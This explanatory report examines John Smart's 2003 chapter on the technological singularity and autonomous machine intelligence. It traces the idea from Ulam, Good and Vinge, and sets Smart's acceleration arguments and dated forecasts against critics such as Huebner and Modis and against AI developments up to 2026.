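# John Smart's 2003 chapter "Considering the Singularity"

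## The chapter, its author and the idea of a singularity

"Considering the Singularity: A Coming World of Autonomous Intelligence (A.I.)" is an essay by the futurist John Smart on the prospect that computers will become intelligent and stop depending on the people who build them. It appeared in 2003 as a chapter of *21st Century Opportunities and Challenges: An Age of Destruction or an Age of Transformation*, a collection that Howard Didsbury edited for the World Future Society. The technological singularity, or "singularity" for short, is the predicted point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast for people to follow.

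Smart wrote the chapter for newcomers. The Acceleration Studies Foundation, which Smart heads, describes it in one line of its online list *Articles and Books* as "a brief introductory explanation" of what accelerating trends in computer autonomy and intelligence imply. A search found no copy of the chapter's full text, so this report draws Smart's argument from other things he wrote and said between 2001 and 2004. The two main sources are an introductory essay (Smart (2001), in *What is the Singularity?*) and an audience member's published notes on a talk Smart gave at Stanford University on 20 May 2003, two months before the book's conference (Chou (2003), in *Understanding the Singularity*). Neither source is part of the chapter, and Smart may have put things differently there.

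### The book and its readers

The World Future Society grew out of a newsletter that Edward Cornish, a Washington journalist, began mailing in 1966. His memoir, *The Search for Foresight* (2007), traces the idea to his dread of nuclear war in 1961 and 1962, when he seriously considered moving his family to Australia. Afterward he wanted to know whether anyone could say anything useful about the future. His 1965 prospectus proposed a society where engineers, demographers and sociologists could compare forecasts, open to "anyone interested enough to pay dues". The society remained open to anyone, and by 2006 it had about 25,000 members in more than eighty countries, according to Wikipedia's *World Future Society*. Readers of its books needed no training in computing or any other field.

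The 2003 volume accompanied the Society's conference in San Francisco on 18–20 July. It has 344 pages and lists 27 essays, averaging about thirteen pages each. Most of them have nothing to do with thinking machines. Smart's chapter comes between Francis McDonough's on how fast national governments will adopt electronic government and Hazel Henderson's on paths to sustainability. Other essays cover education, corporate integrity, heritage buildings and the future of the book. The closest in subject are probably three pieces on identifying and assessing technological risk, Wrye Sententia's essay on cognitive enhancement and Arthur Shostak's on labour unions and computer power. Barry Minkin's essay is about why economic forecasting does not work, whereas Smart held that some parts of the future can be forecast very well.

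Members who read the Society's magazine, *The Futurist*, had met the topic a few weeks earlier in *Exploring the 'Singularity'*, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2003). Smart admired his hosts, and in his 2001 essay he credits Cornish and the Society with a major improvement in the serious study of future scenarios.

The Australian futurist Richard Slaughter thought less of the conference volumes. Looking back on the Society at forty in *Asleep at the wheel*, Slaughter (2008) called Didsbury's collections "profoundly second rate" and said he had never seen anyone quote them. He wrote that authors contributed for the publicity, while the Society got free material to support conferences that brought in money. He knew the series first-hand, since he has an essay in the same book as Smart and had been to about a dozen of the conferences. But his judgement is a personal impression rather than a citation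 count, and he had a grievance because the organisers had once dropped an item of his from the programme without discussion.

Smart's chapter seems to bear him out on the narrow point about quotation, though. The best-known academic treatment of the subject is *The Singularity* (2010), by the philosopher of mind David Chalmers. It cites Smart once, for an online history of the idea that Smart kept up from 1999 to 2008, but does not take up his case for a singularity. The chapter is not in its bibliography, and no citation of the chapter turned up elsewhere.

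### Smart before 2003

Smart had spent about four years building an audience for the subject by the time of the conference. He started the website SingularityWatch in 1999. In 2001 he launched a newsletter, *Accelerating Times*, and set up the "Future Salons", monthly discussion evenings, with Mark Finnern. In June 2002 he published a paper in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why a universe with so many stars shows no sign of other civilisations. He argued that advanced intelligence moves towards ever smaller and denser forms of computation instead of spreading across space.

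He also chaired a nonprofit called the Institute for Accelerating Change, later the Acceleration Studies Foundation. Chou's 2003 page gives its founding year as 2002, but the foundation's archival website gives 2003. The organisation was new when the chapter came out and was about to hold the first of three yearly conferences at Stanford.

Edge's *John Smart*, a short profile from the period, calls Smart a "developmental systems theorist" and lists "computational autonomy" among his interests. The first label refers to his view that complex systems combine unpredictable variation, which he calls evolution, with predictable stages like those of an embryo, which he calls development. Smart thought that technology also had such stages and that the singularity was one of them.

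The Stanford talk took place in the lounge of a student residence. Chou counted 37 slides and about thirty people, half of them students. Smart passed around about two dozen books and urged his listeners to buy any that interested them.

### Where the word came from

The oldest text in the story is *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), a long obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam for his friend, one of the founders of computing, who had died in 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. These gave the appearance, he wrote, of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as we know them. The metaphor was precise for two mathematicians, because an essential singularity in mathematics is a point near which a function does not settle towards any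 value, finite or infinite.

Ulam gives the singularity remark as the gist of a conversation, without quotation marks, and leaves open whether he or von Neumann chose the word. Later writers usually credit the phrase to von Neumann, whom Ulam does quote directly one sentence earlier, on the fear that people might one day lose interest in science. The singularity remark is only about the pace of change and doesn't mention intelligent machines.

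The idea of an ultraintelligent machine comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who defined it as a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of the cleverest person. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people can. Those would design better ones again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) held that human survival depended on building such a machine early, and expected the first one to use "vast artificial neural circuitry".

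Chalmers later laid out Good's reasoning as three premises: there will be machines at least as intelligent as an average human; soon after, there will be machines more intelligent than any human; and soon after that, there will be machines as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each premise assumes that nothing intervenes, such as a war or a decision to stop. The argument also assumes that intelligence can be compared across very different systems, which critics deny.

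Chalmers separates this from a "speed explosion", with which people often run it together. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and suppose that machines as capable as humans take over the work of designing them. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

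with infinitely many doublings inside it. This is the one version of the idea that yields a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. Physics would stop the series long before infinity, as Chalmers says, but it could still run a long way past human speed. Neither explosion requires the other. Machines might get faster without getting any cleverer, or the reverse.

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge named the singularity in the 1980s and gave the idea its standard statement in *Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA symposium (Vinge, 1993). He defined the singularity as the point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and expected it between 2005 and 2030. He thought it would be caused by the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, which he believed could come about in several ways. Computers might "wake up", or large networks together with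 their users might. People might become so closely joined to their machines that the two together counted as superhuman. Advances in biology might improve the human brain directly.

Vinge acknowledged Ulam and Good as predecessors but explained where he differed from them. He thought the remark in Ulam's memoir concerned ordinary progress, whereas he considered superhuman intelligence essential, since without it there would only be "a glut of technical riches". In his view, Good was right about runaway machine intelligence but had not faced its implication, which was that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

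### Three schools, and Smart's place in them

By the mid-2000s, "singularity" referred to several incompatible claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, sorted them into three schools in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). Each school has a modest core claim and a much bolder "strong" claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates named |
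|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth curves, so one can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive | Kurzweil, Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind | Nobody can predict what a mind smarter than their own will do, so the future after that point is unknowable | Vinge |
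| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can build still smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, up to physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

The three schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims mostly conflict. For example, someone who extends today's computing trends past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines to 2099 is predicting what the event-horizon school calls unpredictable. They are also assuming that progress will keep its old pace after much faster minds take it over. Yudkowsky advocated the third school, but his taxonomy has held up well enough for Chalmers to recommend it.

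Smart's 2001 definition belongs to the first school. It defines the singularity as the time when technological change becomes "effectively instantaneous" from the standpoint of present-day biological humans. This definition is about speed, similar to Ulam's, and the argument for it rests on long-run trends in computing. Smart also rejected the event-horizon view, noting that others had proposed that the future beyond the singularity must be incomprehensible, "though we disagree".

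The extent of that disagreement is less clear. Later in the same essay Smart writes that biological humans will not be able to understand the computer-driven world meaningfully unless they alter themselves, making some transition to "transhumanity". For unaltered people, this is close to Vinge's position. The difference seems to be that Smart expected people to be able to make that transition.

Two years later, at Stanford, Smart used a broader definition. He distinguished six kinds of singularity, from the mathematical and the cosmological (black holes, the Big Bang) to the technological, which his slide described as "effective machine consciousness". According to Chou's notes, the technological singularity hypothesis combines at least seven ideas, including the emergence of AI that can compete with humans, a break in the course of events, unknowability and near-instantaneous change. Yudkowsky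 complained about people who mash the schools of singularity thought into "Singularity paste". Smart's list does draw on more than one school, though it keeps the ideas separate. A reader can accept that AI able to compete with humans will emerge without accepting that what follows is unknowable.

### Why "autonomous"

Smart's title uses "AI" to mean "autonomous intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." The change shifts the emphasis from where a machine came from to how it runs. Smart uses "autonomous" for machine intelligence that maintains, improves and directs itself with little human help.

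The term is easiest to understand by contrast with its opposite, intelligence amplification, which means using machines to extend human abilities. Vinge had argued that amplification was probably the easier route to superhuman intelligence. His example was that someone with a doctorate and a good computer workstation could, even in 1993, probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. The workstation does nothing without the person. In his talk, Smart made the same distinction, describing amplification as "direct human empowerment" and "artificial/autonomous intelligence" as the indirect kind. He expected amplification to drive change for decades and autonomy to overtake it gradually.

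Smart treated autonomy as a matter of degree, with each generation of technology needing less human support. Chou's notes describe successive systems as more self-regulating, self-provisioning, self-repairing, self-directing and self-generating. They also give a drawback, which is that these systems would develop from the bottom up, through processes "increasingly opaque" to human observers. Smart saw the beginnings of this in the 1990s, in chip designs produced by software rather than by engineers. This is probably why he was no longer satisfied with the word "artificial", which suggests something that a person designed, when he was describing machines that increasingly had no designer.

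The choice of word affects what would count as evidence for the forecast. Good and Vinge compared machines with the human intellect, while Smart's term concerns how far machines still need people. Intelligence and autonomy don't always occur together. A system might outdo every engineer at design while relying on humans for electricity, repairs and instructions. A bacterium is not intelligent, but it feeds, repairs and copies itself without help. To show that a world of autonomous intelligence is coming, Smart needed trends in both intelligence and autonomy.

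## Why Smart expected autonomous machine intelligence

In its strongest form, Smart's case has five steps:

1. Each new substrate, or physical medium for computation, does the same work with less space, time, energy and matter than the one before.
2. The limit of one substrate therefore doesn't end the trend, because computation moves on to the next.
3. People do less of the design work in each generation of computers.
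4. Electronic signals travel millions of times faster than nerve signals.
5. Human complexity is bounded while that of computers keeps growing, so computers must eventually overtake people.

Most of Smart's evidence concerns the cost of computation. He had much less on autonomy, although his title depends on it.

### Computing with less

Smart called the efficiency trend "MEST compression", after matter, energy, space and time, and he thought it was far older than computers. In his 2001 essay, he listed five epochs of information processing, based on molecules, genes, neurons, culture and technology. An animal with a brain can learn about a new danger in a moment, while a species takes many generations to adapt its genes to it. Computers repeated the pattern within a century, as engineers moved from mechanical to electromechanical parts, then to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

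Smart expected the miniaturisation of integrated circuits, which Moore's Law describes, to reach its limit around 2010. This didn't worry him, because computing power had kept growing through four changes of hardware. That is decent evidence that engineers can replace a technology when it reaches its limit, but it doesn't show that they always will. Computers in 2026 still run on integrated circuits, so the move to a sixth kind of hardware remains untested.

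The older epochs are weaker evidence. Culture, for example, runs on the same neurons as before, so it is not a new physical medium. There is also no agreed unit for comparing the computation in a cell with that in a chip. Accelerating Change's *What is the "Technological Singularity"?* (2004), a web page for the second of Smart's Stanford conferences, claims rising efficiency "per standard computation, however defined".

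At Stanford in 2003, Smart also showed figures from Eric Chaisson's book *Cosmic Evolution* for the energy that flows through a gram of matter each second. Chou recorded 2 ergs for stars, 900 for plants, 150,000 for the human brain and about 100 billion for a Pentium chip. These four appear to be ranked by complexity, but jet engines come in at about 100 million, several hundred times higher than the brain, so the figures don't measure intelligence.

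Smart was confident that the trend would continue because of his theory of evolutionary development, which separates unpredictable variation from predictable stages. He gave the example of identical twins, who grow the same thumbs from the same genes but have different thumbprints. Similarly, nobody could have predicted which company would make which computer, but Smart thought that ever denser and faster computers were inevitable.

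Smart could point to at least one impressive forecast. In 1977 the chemist Richard Dickerson fitted a formula to the number of proteins whose structure scientists had worked out. It predicted 12,066 for 27 March 2001, and the actual count was 12,123. But when someone picks out a curve after it has succeeded, we learn little about how many similar curves failed. Smart ended his talk by asking the audience how they would tell evolutionary randomness from a developmental trajectory, and he needed an answer to support his own theory.

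If MEST compression never stops, intelligence ends up in matter as dense as physics allows, an end point Smart called the "developmental singularity". He speculated that intelligent life might turn into a black hole that "bounces" to create a new universe, an idea he connected with the physicist Lee Smolin. The Acceleration Studies Foundation lists his 2004 summary under the title "What I Believe But Cannot Prove", and two decades later it still wrote on its home page that science "has yet to validate" several of the processes involved. The case for autonomous machines only requires the efficiency gains to last until machines overtake people, which Smart thought was decades away, so it doesn't depend on any of this speculation.

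### Speed and the crossing curves

The Accelerating Change page puts electronics at "at least seven million times faster" than biological information processing. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, and

31,600,000 ÷ 7,000,000 ≈ 4.5 seconds.

At that rate, a machine that copied a brain signal for signal would do a year of the brain's processing in about four and a half seconds.

The figure of seven million compares the speed of signals, not the speed of thought. The biological signals are electrical pulses along nerve fibres and chemicals diffusing between nerve cells. The speed of light divided by seven million is about 43 metres per second, an ordinary speed for a nerve pulse. How fast a system thinks also depends on how many signals a thought requires and how many can travel at once, and the brain sends enormous numbers in parallel. Smart's foundation traced the electronic advantage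 back to the time of the nineteenth-century physicist Michael Faraday, but telegraph lines had that advantage too and couldn't think. The ratio gives some idea of how fast a machine mind might run, but no reason to expect that anyone will build one.

The crossing of the two curves appears in *SINGULARITY WATCH* (2004), an extract from Smart's website that a Portuguese-language blog reprinted. It describes computer complexity as growing at a "double exponential" pace, meaning that the doubling time keeps shrinking, while human complexity is "finite and bounded". A curve that grows without limit will eventually cross any flat line, but the conclusion follows only if both curves measure the same thing. Pocket calculators passed people at arithmetic long ago without matching their other abilities. A computer with more processing power than a brain still needs a program that turns that power into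 intelligence.

Intelligence may also become harder to increase as it grows. Ramez Naam, quoted by the essayist Gwern, argued that a mind of intelligence 2 is probably more than twice as hard to create as a mind of intelligence 1. If the difficulty rises with the square of intelligence, a hundredfold increase in computing yields only a tenfold increase in intelligence. If it rises exponentially, each doubling of computing adds the same fixed amount of intelligence. Under an ordinary Moore's Law, intelligence would then grow linearly, eventually passing the human level but without an explosion. If computing grew double-exponentially, intelligence would still grow exponentially. Much therefore depends on whether Smart was right that computing grows double-exponentially.

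### Whether growth levels off

Critics expected growth in computing to follow an S-curve, like that of bacteria in a dish, which double in number until they run out of food. The early part of such a curve is almost impossible to tell from exponential growth. Smart called S-curve arguments "astonishingly irrelevant" to information processing as a whole. He replied that any one technology has a limit, but information processing keeps growing by moving to a substrate that needs fewer resources. In his Stanford talk, he added that living populations level off because they exhaust their resources or meet competitors of similar complexity. He thought computation faced neither problem.

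This reply doesn't account for total energy use, which can rise even as each calculation uses less energy. If the energy per calculation halves while the number of calculations rises tenfold, total energy use rises fivefold. Smart also accepted an ultimate limit at the Planck scale, the smallest scale that has meaning in current physics, so he too believed in an S-curve, though one with a very distant top. His forecast can be right only if that top lies above human intelligence, and we can't tell whether it does from the history of vacuum tubes and transistors.

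Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy weapons centre, contributed data to the dispute in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005). He took about 7,200 important events since the Dark Ages from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each year by the world's population. A curve fitted to these rates peaked in 1873 and then fell throughout the twentieth century, despite better education and the invention of the computer. American patents per head peaked around 1915.

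Huebner modelled the rate of innovation *r* in year *t* as a bell curve, which for a constant population is

*r*(*t*) = (*k*/σ) · exp(−(*t* − μ)² / 2σ²),

where μ is the peak year, σ sets the width and *k* the overall size. After adjusting it for population growth, he took the total area under the curve as all the technology that would ever be worth developing. By 2004, he calculated, humanity had already developed 85% of it.

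His data do show a slowdown per person, but the 85% figure is much less certain. A bell curve has a finite area, so fitting one always produces a limit. The total number of innovations was also higher in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth, but it grew more slowly than the population.

Smart published a review of Huebner's paper. According to a passage quoted in the comments on stbalbach's *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), he looked up newer figures and found that patents per head had returned to 95% of their peak. The two sets of figures may not be comparable, since Huebner counted only patents issued to US residents and Smart used different patent office tables.

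Smart's main answer was that innovation had moved "under the hood". He told Adler (2005), in *Entering a dark age of innovation*, that a modern car's design, supply chain and manufacture involve a huge amount of computation that nobody records as an invention. Bailey (2005), in *Creative Accounting*, illustrated the point with a Model T and a Toyota Prius, which are both automobiles but have very different technology inside. Huebner was not persuaded, and told Adler that an innovation is probably minor if the people who chronicle technology don't notice it.

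Smart's answer is hard to test, because acceleration could then be happening whether we see a slowdown or a speed-up. He admitted to Adler that "we're not measuring that very well". Later evidence is fairly favourable to Huebner's view, at least for human researchers. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports a 2012 comparison by Woodley, in which Huebner's index correlated at 0.865 with figures from Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment*. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, whose work Wladawsky-Berger (2018) summarises, found that research effort was rising substantially across many industries while its productivity was falling sharply.

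However, none of this rules out a takeover by machines. Huebner himself suggested that the limit might lie in the human brain rather than in technology, in which case his data support Smart's premise that human ability is bounded. He also listed artificial intelligence among the inventions that might raise the rate again.

### Bostrom's case without a universal law

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a similar conclusion without a theory of cosmic history. He also wrote for futurists, and the journal *Futures* printed his article, *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (Bostrom, 2000), with commentaries in 2003. He said a machine would need hardware, software and a means of input and output to match a person. Input and output were easy, since cameras, speakers and robotic arms already existed.

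For hardware, Bostrom used estimates of the brain's processing power from 100 million to 100 billion MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The best supercomputer of the time reached about 10 million, and IBM was planning one with over a billion for around 2005. Getting from there to the highest estimate would take a hundredfold increase, or between six and seven doublings. At two years per doubling, that would happen before 2019.

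Software was the hard part, and Bostrom said he couldn't rigorously predict when it would be ready. He argued that the problem must be solvable, since human brains have solved it. Researchers might learn enough about the brain to copy how it learns, which would produce something like a toddler that still needed an education. Or they might scan a preserved brain in fine detail and simulate it.

Bostrom's argument is more modest than Smart's, and stronger for that reason. He called Moore's Law "merely an observed regularity" that could fail at any time, and he needed it to hold for only another couple of decades. He treated hardware and software separately, so a reader can accept his hardware estimate and still doubt his view of software. He also allowed that AI research might run into diminishing returns. Smart adds the claim that people would gradually drop out of the development process.

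### Evolution or training

Smart expected evolution to solve the software problem. In evolutionary computation, a program generates many variants of a design, tests them, keeps the best and varies those again. His example at Stanford was a model wing on a pole, with electronic muscles, that learned to fly in three hours. *SINGULARITY WATCH* suggests that this sort of process might take digital systems from insect to human intelligence in about 40 years, with human guidance "only minimally required".

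Researchers were already trying to evolve artificial brains. In 1997 a group at the ATR laboratories in Kyoto ordered a machine that could evolve a circuit of more than 1,000 artificial neurons in about a second, according to Times Higher Education's *Cutting edge*. People still did much of the work, with an engineer specifying what each circuit should do and a "brain architect" designing the whole brain.

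The AI systems of 2026 were developed differently. They are large neural networks, with billions of adjustable numbers, that learn mainly from material people have produced. During training, a program has the network predict, say, the next word in a text, measures the error and slightly adjusts all the numbers to reduce it. This process involves no random mutation or population of competing designs. The systems also learned to write fluent prose without first acquiring the abilities of simpler animals, such as an insect's ability to walk.

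Smart was broadly right about what these networks would be like. Nobody designs their inner workings piece by piece, even the people who build them find them opaque, and they are loosely "biologically-inspired", as the Accelerating Change page put it. But he underestimated how much they would learn from people. Bostrom's comparison to a toddler that needs teaching is closer to what happened, although engineers needed less knowledge of the brain than he expected.

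### How much of AI's development AI does

Smart claimed that computers were becoming more autonomous but gave no way to measure this. The Accelerating Change page describes each generation of computers as "increasingly human autonomous" in replicating its complexity, "again however defined". IETI's *Who We Are*, a profile of Smart, defines computational autonomy as "human-independent machine and infrastructure learning" but gives no unit. The choice of unit can decide whether autonomy appears to be increasing. Chip-design software reduces the human work per transistor, but a company might still need more engineers than before because its chips have so many more transistors.

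*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, comes closer to a measure. It rates how much of the company's AI research and development its own model, Claude, performs, on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation.

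By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

An earlier experiment at Anthropic measured how often Claude matched a human researcher's choice of what to try next at a difficult point in a project. Claude did so 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

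These figures are the best evidence so far for Smart's view that people would do less and less of the design work. They come from a single company over a few months, and Claude's ratings of its own role may be inaccurate. They also cover only research and development. Smart's idea of autonomy included machines that supply and repair themselves, but the chip factories and power stations that Claude depends on still need people to run them.

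## When it was supposed to happen

Smart was more confident that machines would become autonomous than he was about when. The dates below, which range from 2020 to 2144, come from his other writing and talks of the period, not from the 2003 chapter. Most are other people's forecasts that he was summarising, and only one seems to be his own.

### Smart's dates and those of his rivals

In the 2001 essay, Smart put the singularity "some 20 to 140 years from now", depending on which theorist or futurist the reader agreed with. That meant between 2021 and 2141, a range so wide that the forecast could hardly be proved wrong in his lifetime. His foundation used the same figures on its Accelerating Change page in 2004, which moved the range to between 2024 and 2144. Three years is a small change on that scale, but a forecast given in years from now moves later whenever it is repeated unchanged.

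In 1993, Vinge wrote that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. He then recalled the writer Charles Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had been saying this for thirty years. To avoid "a relative-time ambiguity", he added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. In a passage that Vinge quotes, Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, a forecast that had already failed by the time Smart wrote. Kurzweil settled on 2029 for human-level machine intelligence and 2045 for the singularity.

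The 2004 extract from *SINGULARITY WATCH* gives two sets of dates. Smart wrote that some forecasters expected human-equivalent machine intelligence by 2030 and others by 2070. The second set is based on the growth of scientific and general information, whose doubling time had fallen from 15 years in the 1960s to between five and seven years by 2001. Some observers expected it to keep falling until change seemed instantaneous to a human, between about 2020 and 2060. Smart considered this independent but "still circumstantial" evidence. It isn't very independent, since by 2001 scientists were using computers to produce and store much of that information.

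A rough calculation shows how such a date arises. Suppose the doubling time fell from 15 years in 1965 to six in 2001, an average of three months a year. If it kept falling at that rate, it would reach zero in 2025. If it instead fell by a fixed percentage each year, it would never reach zero, and growth would keep getting faster without becoming infinite on any date. Smart claimed this second pattern, a double exponential, for computers. Predicting a date from it requires choosing a threshold, such as the complexity of a human brain, and estimating when computers will cross it.

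Smart's own date seems to be "circa 2060", which appears in Chou's notes on the Stanford talk. Smart expected that an AI, and soon others, would then claim to be self-aware, and that people would begin transferring their personalities to machines. This is thirty years after the latest date Vinge expected and fifteen years after Kurzweil's, so Smart was the most cautious of the three.

### The developmental spiral

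The year 2060 is the last date in a table that Smart called the developmental spiral, which divides human history into ever shorter ages. He introduced it on a slide as "the coolest thing I'm telling you tonight". The table starts with a Hominid Age two million years ago and passes through tribes, agriculture and empires. The last five ages are the Scientific (380 years), the Industrial (180, ending in 1950), the Information (70, ending in 2020), the Symbiotic (30, ending in 2050) and the Autonomy (10, ending in 2060).

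Smart also divided the time since 1390 into "subcycles". The first lasts 110 years, and each of the next ten is ten years shorter than the one before. Their total length is

110 + 100 + 90 + … + 10 = 660 years,

and 1390 + 660 = 2050. The series has to stop there, because the next subcycle would last no time at all. Smart reached 2060 by adding a further decade, in which he imagined cycles of five, two and one years. Any list of periods that shrinks by a fixed amount will run out on a fixed date, whatever happens in those periods.

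The longer ages follow a different rule, with each lasting roughly 0.4 times as long as the one before. If an age of length *a* comes before a series that shrinks by a ratio *r*, the rest of the series takes

*ar* + *ar*² + *ar*³ + … = *ar* / (1 − *r*).

After the ten-year Autonomy Age, this gives 10 × 0.4 / 0.6, or about 7 more years, so the series ends around 2067.

That agrees fairly well with 2060, but only because the calculation includes Smart's own predictions. When he spoke in 2003, only the Scientific and Industrial ages were complete. The Information Age had 17 years to run, and the two ages after it had not begun. The ratio between the two completed ages is 180/380, or 0.47, which puts the end of the series in 2112. The notes are also inconsistent. They date the Scientific Age from 1500 to 1770, which is 270 years, but the figure of 380 is correct only if the age begins in 1390,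 when the subcycles begin. If it begins in 1500, the ratio is two thirds and the series ends in 2310.

| Periods used | How they shrink | End of the series |
|---|---|---|
| Subcycles from 1390 | By ten years each time | 2050 |
| Last five ages, including the predicted ones | To about 0.4 of the one before | 2067 |
| Scientific Age (from 1390) and Industrial Age | To 0.47 of the one before | 2112 |
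| Scientific Age (from 1500) and Industrial Age | To 0.67 of the one before | 2310 |

Moving the start of one age by 110 years therefore moves the calculated date of the singularity by almost two centuries. The ratio is no steadier for the older ages. Going by their starting dates, the second age lasted 4% as long as the first, while the sixth lasted about 60% as long as the fifth. Smart called his account of the final cycles a "caricature", and he may have meant the spiral to illustrate acceleration rather than to calculate a date.

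### Modis's objection

Theodore Modis, a physicist and business forecaster, used a similar series to argue that change was about to slow down. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, took thirteen lists of turning points since the Big Bang and measured the growth of complexity by the gaps between them. He assumed that all the milestones were equally important, and that a milestone's importance is the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. It follows that

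added complexity = constant ÷ years until the next milestone,

so halving the gap doubles the added complexity. He fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to the results, preferred the S-curve, and concluded that complexity was already growing as fast as it ever would. Members of the World Future Society could read his case in the May–June 2003 issue of *The Futurist*, shortly before Smart's chapter came out.

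Modis acknowledged that such data are weak. Kurzweil had used Modis's lists in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and Modis explained where they came from in *The Singularity Myth* (2006). One list had arrived without dates, so Modis supplied them. Another consisted of his own guesses, and one source was a biology professor's homework assignment on the internet. Kurzweil had also counted the average of the earlier lists as another independent source. Smart's spiral is open to the same criticism, since it is one person's list, with most of the dates rounded to the nearest ten years.

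The best reply is that people working separately have found a similar pattern. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, showed that Kurzweil's milestones fit a simple curve that becomes infinite around 2029. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov had compiled a list from other sources, and it gave nearly the same date. This makes it less likely that the acceleration is one author's invention, although all such authors may remember the recent past in more detail.

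Even so, Korotayev thought the date more likely to mark an inflection point, after which change slows, than a singularity. Population history supports him. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster published an equation that described past population growth almost perfectly and became infinite around 2027. But population growth has since slowed, and Modis dates the peak in the yearly increase to 1997.

Modis's two curves also gave dates we can check. He dated the latest milestone, the internet, to 1995. The exponential put the next one in 2008 and the S-curve in 2033. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update*, written with twenty more years of data, he noted that the exponential had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018 and that none had appeared. According to *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012), the exponential also implied more milestones in 2025 alone than in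 the whole twentieth century, which plainly didn't happen. These failed predictions count against the fastest version of accelerating change but not against Smart's dates, because no subcycle in his spiral ends between 2020 and 2040.

Modis's preferred S-curve also missed, by ten years. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) counts AI as a milestone and dates it to 2023, but the curve had forecast the milestone for 2033. The last three gaps between his milestones are 46, 46 and 28 years, and the latest is the shortest of all. He still thinks complexity is peaking because he expects the next milestone only around 2050, so his conclusion depends on a forecast, much as Smart's did. If the next milestone comes in 2050, 27 years after AI, then AI will have added about as much complexity as the internet did. If it comes in 2035, AI will have added more than twice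 as much, and the peak will not be in sight.

Modis also answered Smart and Kurzweil's argument that computing escapes each limit by moving to new hardware. He agreed that growth often consists of a chain of S-curves, but held that the chain as a whole follows a larger S-curve. As that larger curve nears its ceiling, the individual steps become smaller and shorter. By his figures, when steps last 30% as long as the longest one, the whole process is about 87% complete. Smart's 1990–2020 subcycle lasts 27% as long as his first.

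The shrinking periods could be a sign of acceleration or of exhaustion, depending on how much changes in each. If the computer revolution of 1990–2020 changed as much as the scientific revolution of 1500–1600, change has sped up more than threefold, but if it changed much less, the process may be running down. Neither man had a reliable way to measure how much changed in each period.

According to Wikipedia (2015), Smart disputed both Modis's and Huebner's conclusions. He replied to Huebner that much innovation now happens where nobody records it. That would weaken Modis's case too, but it would also weaken Smart's developmental spiral, which is a list of the changes that people noticed.

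### The stages against events

Smart told his Stanford audience to test forecasts after two or three years and again after five to ten, and his own forecasts are now 23 years old.

Smart predicted a "linguistic user interface" for 2020–2040, meaning that people would operate computers by ordinary conversation. The AI company OpenAI released ChatGPT, which works this way, in November 2022. By October 2025 it had more than 800 million weekly users, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman*. In its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, OpenAI put its total across all products at 1.2 billion, or about one person in seven. This is probably Smart's most successful dated forecast, because he was right about both the technology and its wide use, although he allowed a twenty-year window.

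Autonomy came sooner than Smart expected. He predicted "significant though still limited autonomy" in the 2040s, with intelligence amplification still the main driver of change. AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, already fit that description by 2026. In December, Radar Digital reported that a team of Google DeepMind's agents had proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory, with a mathematician guiding them.

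For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six AI models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Smart's "strong autonomy", which he dated to 2050, also requires technology that supplies and repairs itself, and nothing in 2026 comes close.

His social forecasts are harder to score. He expected an "Age of Materialism" to unravel slowly between 2020 and 2040, as people in rich countries chose simpler lives, but he gave no measure of materialism. Materialism doesn't seem to have declined much so far. In an essay for the study *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, Smart (2026) acknowledges that people may rightly fear the further growth of "wasteful, consumer-driven capitalism".

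The event Smart chose to mark 2060, an AI claiming to be self-aware, is also a poor test. A language model that has learned from human writing can claim to be self-aware if someone asks it to, and the claim is weak evidence that it is. In 2026, Smart still wrote that AIs will "eventually" claim to be conscious.

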